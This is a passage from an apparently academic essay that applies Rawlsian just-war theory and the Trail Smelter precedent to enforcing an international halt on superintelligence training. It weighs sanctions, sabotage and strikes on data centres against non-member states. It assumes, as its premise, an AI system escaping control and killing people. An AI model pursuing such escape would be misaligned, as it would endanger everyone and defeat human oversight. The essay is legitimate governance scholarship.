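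Uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every society, so it would meet even this stricter condition. But Williams does not consider that the civilians bombed in an AI emergency might live in a liberal or decent country whose government had misjudged a safety test. In Rawls's examples, the civilians live in states that started an unjust war. Representatives who did not know whether their people would be dropping the bombs or sheltering from them would so want a narrow exemption.

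Members of a settlement who wanted to stop a training run would need to disable chips and power supplies, and killing civilians would not help them do it. Any civilian deaths would be side effects, which the ordinary rules on proportionality already cover. The settlement could therefore ban direct attacks on civilians without making training runs much harder to stop.

### Danger without hostility

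Suppose a company trains a system that it sincerely expects to cure cancer, while independent scientists see a 5 per cent chance that the system will escape control and kill people everywhere. The company's government does not intend to harm anyone. Training the system is not an armed attack, so it does not meet the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which requires armed force, or the condition in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The draft halt still cites Article 51, on the ground that such a danger may develop too fast for states to wait. Calling the training an armed attack misdescribes what the company's government is doing wrong.

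A dispute about air pollution is a better guide. In the early twentieth century, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Nobody thought Canada had attacked the United States, but in 1941 an arbitral tribunal still held Canada responsible. It reasoned that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, when there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal awarded compensation and required controls on the smelter.

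Dangerous AI could wrong foreigners in a similar way, except that nobody could pay compensation after an extinction, so any remedy would have to come before the harm. But countries expose one another to small risks all the time, for example by letting airliners fly over a border, and most of these risks wrong no one. A training run with a negligible chance of disaster would be neither aggression nor a wrongful imposition of risk.

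### The argument from risk imposition

The case for acting against a state that has neither joined nor attacked anyone can now be put as follows.

1. A state wrongs people abroad if it exposes them to a serious risk of death without a justification they have sufficient reason to accept.
2. People whom a state wrongs in this way may take necessary and proportionate steps to remove the risk, even if the state means them no harm.
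3. Training a sufficiently powerful AI system exposes people abroad to such a risk.
4. A state does not gain permission to impose the risk by staying out of a settlement.
5. Therefore, people abroad may take necessary and proportionate steps against a state that trains such a system, even if it never joined.

Premise 4 is the easiest to accept, since a country that refuses to sign a treaty about a river still may not poison the river. Premise 1 leaves the state a defence. The state might show that the system would save so many lives abroad that even the people at risk should want it, and the members would have to consider that argument.

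Premise 2 applies even to a government that has made an honest mistake. This may seem harsh, but bystanders may ram a car off the road if its driver has had a stroke and it is heading for a crowd. Because the driver has done nothing wrong, the bystanders should choose the method that hurts the driver least. A government that knowingly ignores good evidence has less claim to such care, but its population's claim is no weaker.

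Most of the disagreement will be about premise 3. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put it at 10 to 25 per cent. These estimates are for AI as a whole, but members deciding whether to stop a particular project would need to know how dangerous that project was and how much of the danger their action would remove.

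Suppose a strike on a data centre would kill 500 people and carry a 2 per cent chance of starting a war that killed 50 million. The expected death toll is about a million. If all lives count equally, the strike has to reduce the risk of human extinction by more than about 1 in 8,200 to save more people than it kills in expectation. Two analysts who disagree only about how dangerous the project is could therefore reach opposite conclusions. One who expects the strike to cut the risk by 1 percentage point will count 82 million lives saved and approve, while one who expects a cut of 1 in 100,000 will count 82,000 and refuse.

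The same arithmetic can also justify far too much. Cutting the risk of human extinction by 1 in 1,000 saves 8.2 million lives in expectation, so counting lives alone would permit deliberately destroying a large city to achieve it. Rawls insists that such calculations stay within fixed limits on the conduct of war, partly because in 1945 they overrode the doubts of those who felt the Allies were going too far. An AI settlement needs such limits even more, because multiplying a guessed probability by the whole human population nearly always gives a large number.

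Members should also demand better evidence for harsher measures. A government can reverse a decision to withhold chips if its fears prove wrong, so reasonable suspicion may be enough. For a strike, the tribunal's standard of clear and convincing evidence seems about right, and scientists from countries with no stake in the dispute should be able to check the evidence.

### Preventive war, pretext and escalation

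A pre-emptive strike responds to an imminent attack, while a preventive war is meant to stop a danger that may develop later. Williams notes that Rawls leaves open whether peoples may engage in either. In practice, states tolerate prevention much less than pre-emption. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq went on to pursue nuclear weapons in secret. The usual worry is that almost any growing power may look dangerous in ten years' time, so a general permission for preventive war would make peace rare.

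This rule is hard to apply to AI because a training run has no equivalent of troops massing at a border. The drafters say that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so the last chance to stop a project may pass before the danger is obvious. But that supports only a limited exception. Members could act against a particular run that was under way or about to start if waiting would lose the last good chance to stop it. They could not attack a country merely because it had many chips and talented engineers.

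A government might also invoke AI safety to hide other motives. Rawls admits that the United States overthrew elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran, and says it appealed to national security while serving economic interests. The temptation would be stronger with AI, because much of the evidence would be secret and the states best able to act would often be commercial rivals of the state they accused. One reason the MIRI Technical Governance Team gives for banning outsiders' AI services is that these services could undercut members' companies. The ban may be justified if an outsider's service is cheap because it skipped safety tests, but a ban that only protects members' profits is not a safety measure.

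Under the draft halt, the Executive Council reviews each Protective Action only afterwards, and since the council needs consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Roberts emphasises that in Rawls's theory no state is the sole judge of its own use of force, because a confederation of peoples would decide. An AI settlement could follow this by requiring approval before any sabotage or strike from an independent panel that excluded states with something to gain. If there were no time for prior approval, the panel could meet within days of the action and order it to stop.

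Escalation is harder to prevent with rules. Members may promise one another not to retaliate, but a non-member whose data centre they bomb has made no such promise. The MIRI Technical Governance Team itself warns that partial adoption raises the odds of war. It also expects that members with their own computing hardware may abandon the agreement and start racing if they doubt that anyone can stop an outsider's project.

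If the target had nuclear weapons, a strike might carry a 5 per cent risk of a war that would kill a billion people. To be proportionate, the strike would then have to reduce extinction risk by more than 0.6 percentage points, about 50 times as much as before. Proportionality therefore protects powerful states better than weak ones. That is unfair to weak states, but bombing powerful states as well would not make the unfairness easier to bear. A better response is to use sanctions and export controls on powerful states at least as readily as on weak ones.

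### Three refusers

Suppose Kazanistan refuses to sign because two governments could rewrite the terms without its consent, but offers to observe the training limit anyway and admit inspectors from neutral countries. It would then be no more dangerous than a member, and sanctions would only prevent its independence. The members should either change the rule that lets two governments amend the terms or accept Kazanistan's offer. The draft halt would do neither, since it denies chips to all non-parties, even those that observe the limit.

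Suppose that Kazanistan, still angry about the terms, begins an AI training run that independent scientists consider seriously dangerous. Its complaint was a good reason not to sign, but it does not justify endangering people in Peru. Other states may stop the run. If they had refused to discuss fairer terms, they would share the blame for the need to intervene, and they should still offer those terms before doing anything drastic.

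Another state that might refuse is a dictatorship that has already invaded one neighbour and plans to subdue the rest with advanced AI. These neighbours can appeal to self-defence as well as to the risk of an accident. The system would threaten them even if the dictatorship's engineers could control it perfectly, because that control would make it a better weapon. Members may therefore deny the dictatorship chips long before it starts training, and they need less proof that the system itself is unsafe. The aggressive plan justifies this, not the label "outlaw state". A government that persecutes a minority but fully complies with the training limit deserves pressure over the persecution, but it has given nobody a reason to enforce clause 1.

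The last refuser is a liberal democracy that hosts the world's leading AI companies. Its government trusts them to control what they build and would rather stay ahead than stop. Rawls's theory gives little guidance here because he expects well-ordered peoples never to fight one another. Yet this country may be closer to superintelligence than either of the others, and an uncontrolled system would kill just as many people if an elected government had licensed it. The country's voters may accept great risks for themselves, but they have no authority to accept them for people in other countries, such as Indonesia.

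Democracy does change which means are necessary. In a democracy, foreign scientists can publish their evidence, testify to the legislature and try to persuade voters, who can remove the government. Other states should give these methods longer to work than they would in the dictatorship, if there is time. These states also have more leverage than they may think. As the MIRI Technical Governance Team points out, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle embargo the United States, although both depend on American protection and would be very reluctant to try.

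Regime type therefore affects how far others can trust a government's intentions and which measures they should try first, but not whether the government may expose foreigners to a serious risk of death. The argument from risk imposition could not justify an AI settlement that allowed strikes on laboratories in authoritarian states but only letters of concern to liberal ones.

### From withheld benefits to force

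Withholding the benefits in clause 4 needs the least justification, because members need not share their gains with a state that keeps the freedom they gave up. If Kazanistan observed the limit without signing, it would have a fair claim to some of the benefits. Medicines should never be withheld, because patients in a defiant country did not choose its AI policy, and refusing them a vaccine would do almost nothing to stop a training run.

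An export ban is necessary only for chips that could contribute to dangerous training. Sixteen H100 chips would need about two years to reach the draft's main limit, so selling that many to a hospital is fairly safe. But a government that bought sixteen for each of a hundred hospitals and then connected all the chips could reach the limit in about a week. Members could ask buyers to account for their chips, or could rent out time on supervised clusters instead of selling chips. A total ban would be proportionate only if a country refused every such arrangement and there was good reason to suspect a dangerous project.

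General trade sanctions go further because they put pressure on people who have nothing to do with AI. The sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s caused widespread hardship and left Saddam Hussein in power. Members should first sanction the companies building the system, the officials protecting them, and their suppliers of power and cooling equipment. They should impose broader sanctions only if they have evidence that these could change the government's mind in time, since a training run may take only a few months and sanctions often take years to work.

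Sabotage can work faster and may kill no one. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. But it only delayed Iran's nuclear programme, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Malicious code can also spread beyond its target, and a data centre that trains a dangerous model may also store a hospital's records. Sabotage would be justified only against an identified training run, with essential services protected, and after milder measures had failed or become too slow. Members should also know how they would use the time they gained.

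Force has to meet all these conditions and have a real chance of success. Bombing chips can stop a system that is still in training, but it may achieve nothing once someone has copied the finished model elsewhere. Before a strike, members should publish an offer stating what the government must do to avoid it, unless the warning would let the government move the project. They should aim at hardware and choose a time when few people are in the building. Engineers who work on a civilian system are civilians, even if they are best able to rebuild it.

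### Why inspection and values differ from the limit

A state that refuses inspectors under clause 2 leaves other countries unable to tell whether they are in danger, though the refusal is not dangerous in itself. They may reasonably watch the country by satellite and refuse to sell it chips that they cannot trace, but they may not treat its secrecy as proof of a dangerous run. Iraq's long obstruction of inspectors helped to convince many governments, wrongly, that it still had banned weapons in 2003. Members would need other evidence, such as intercepted plans or a warning from an engineer on the project, before they considered sabotage or force.

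A breach of clause 5 does not usually endanger anyone abroad. If Kazanistan's chatbots refuse to discuss whether a Christian should be able to hold high office, Christians in Kazanistan have a complaint, but people in Canada are no less safe. Premise 3 of the argument fails here, so the argument gives Canada no right to impose sanctions, let alone to sabotage the chatbots. Canadians may still criticise the policy, and Canadian companies may refuse to build the censorship tools.

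If a government used AI to find and kill members of a minority, other states could have grounds to intervene because of the killings, as in the case of the imagined Aztecs. Those grounds would be just as strong if the government had used paper lists or had never heard of the settlement, so Clause 5 would add nothing to them.

The settlement should require members to lift any measure they took over dangerous training once inspectors confirm that the training has stopped, even if the country still restricts political speech. Members might be tempted to use the penalties for clause 1 to enforce clause 5, by keeping a chip embargo in place until the country also allowed free political speech. By then the embargo would no longer be necessary for anyone's safety, and keeping it would confirm the suspicion, common among governments that distrust the West, that talk of AI risk is a cover for changing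 how they rule.
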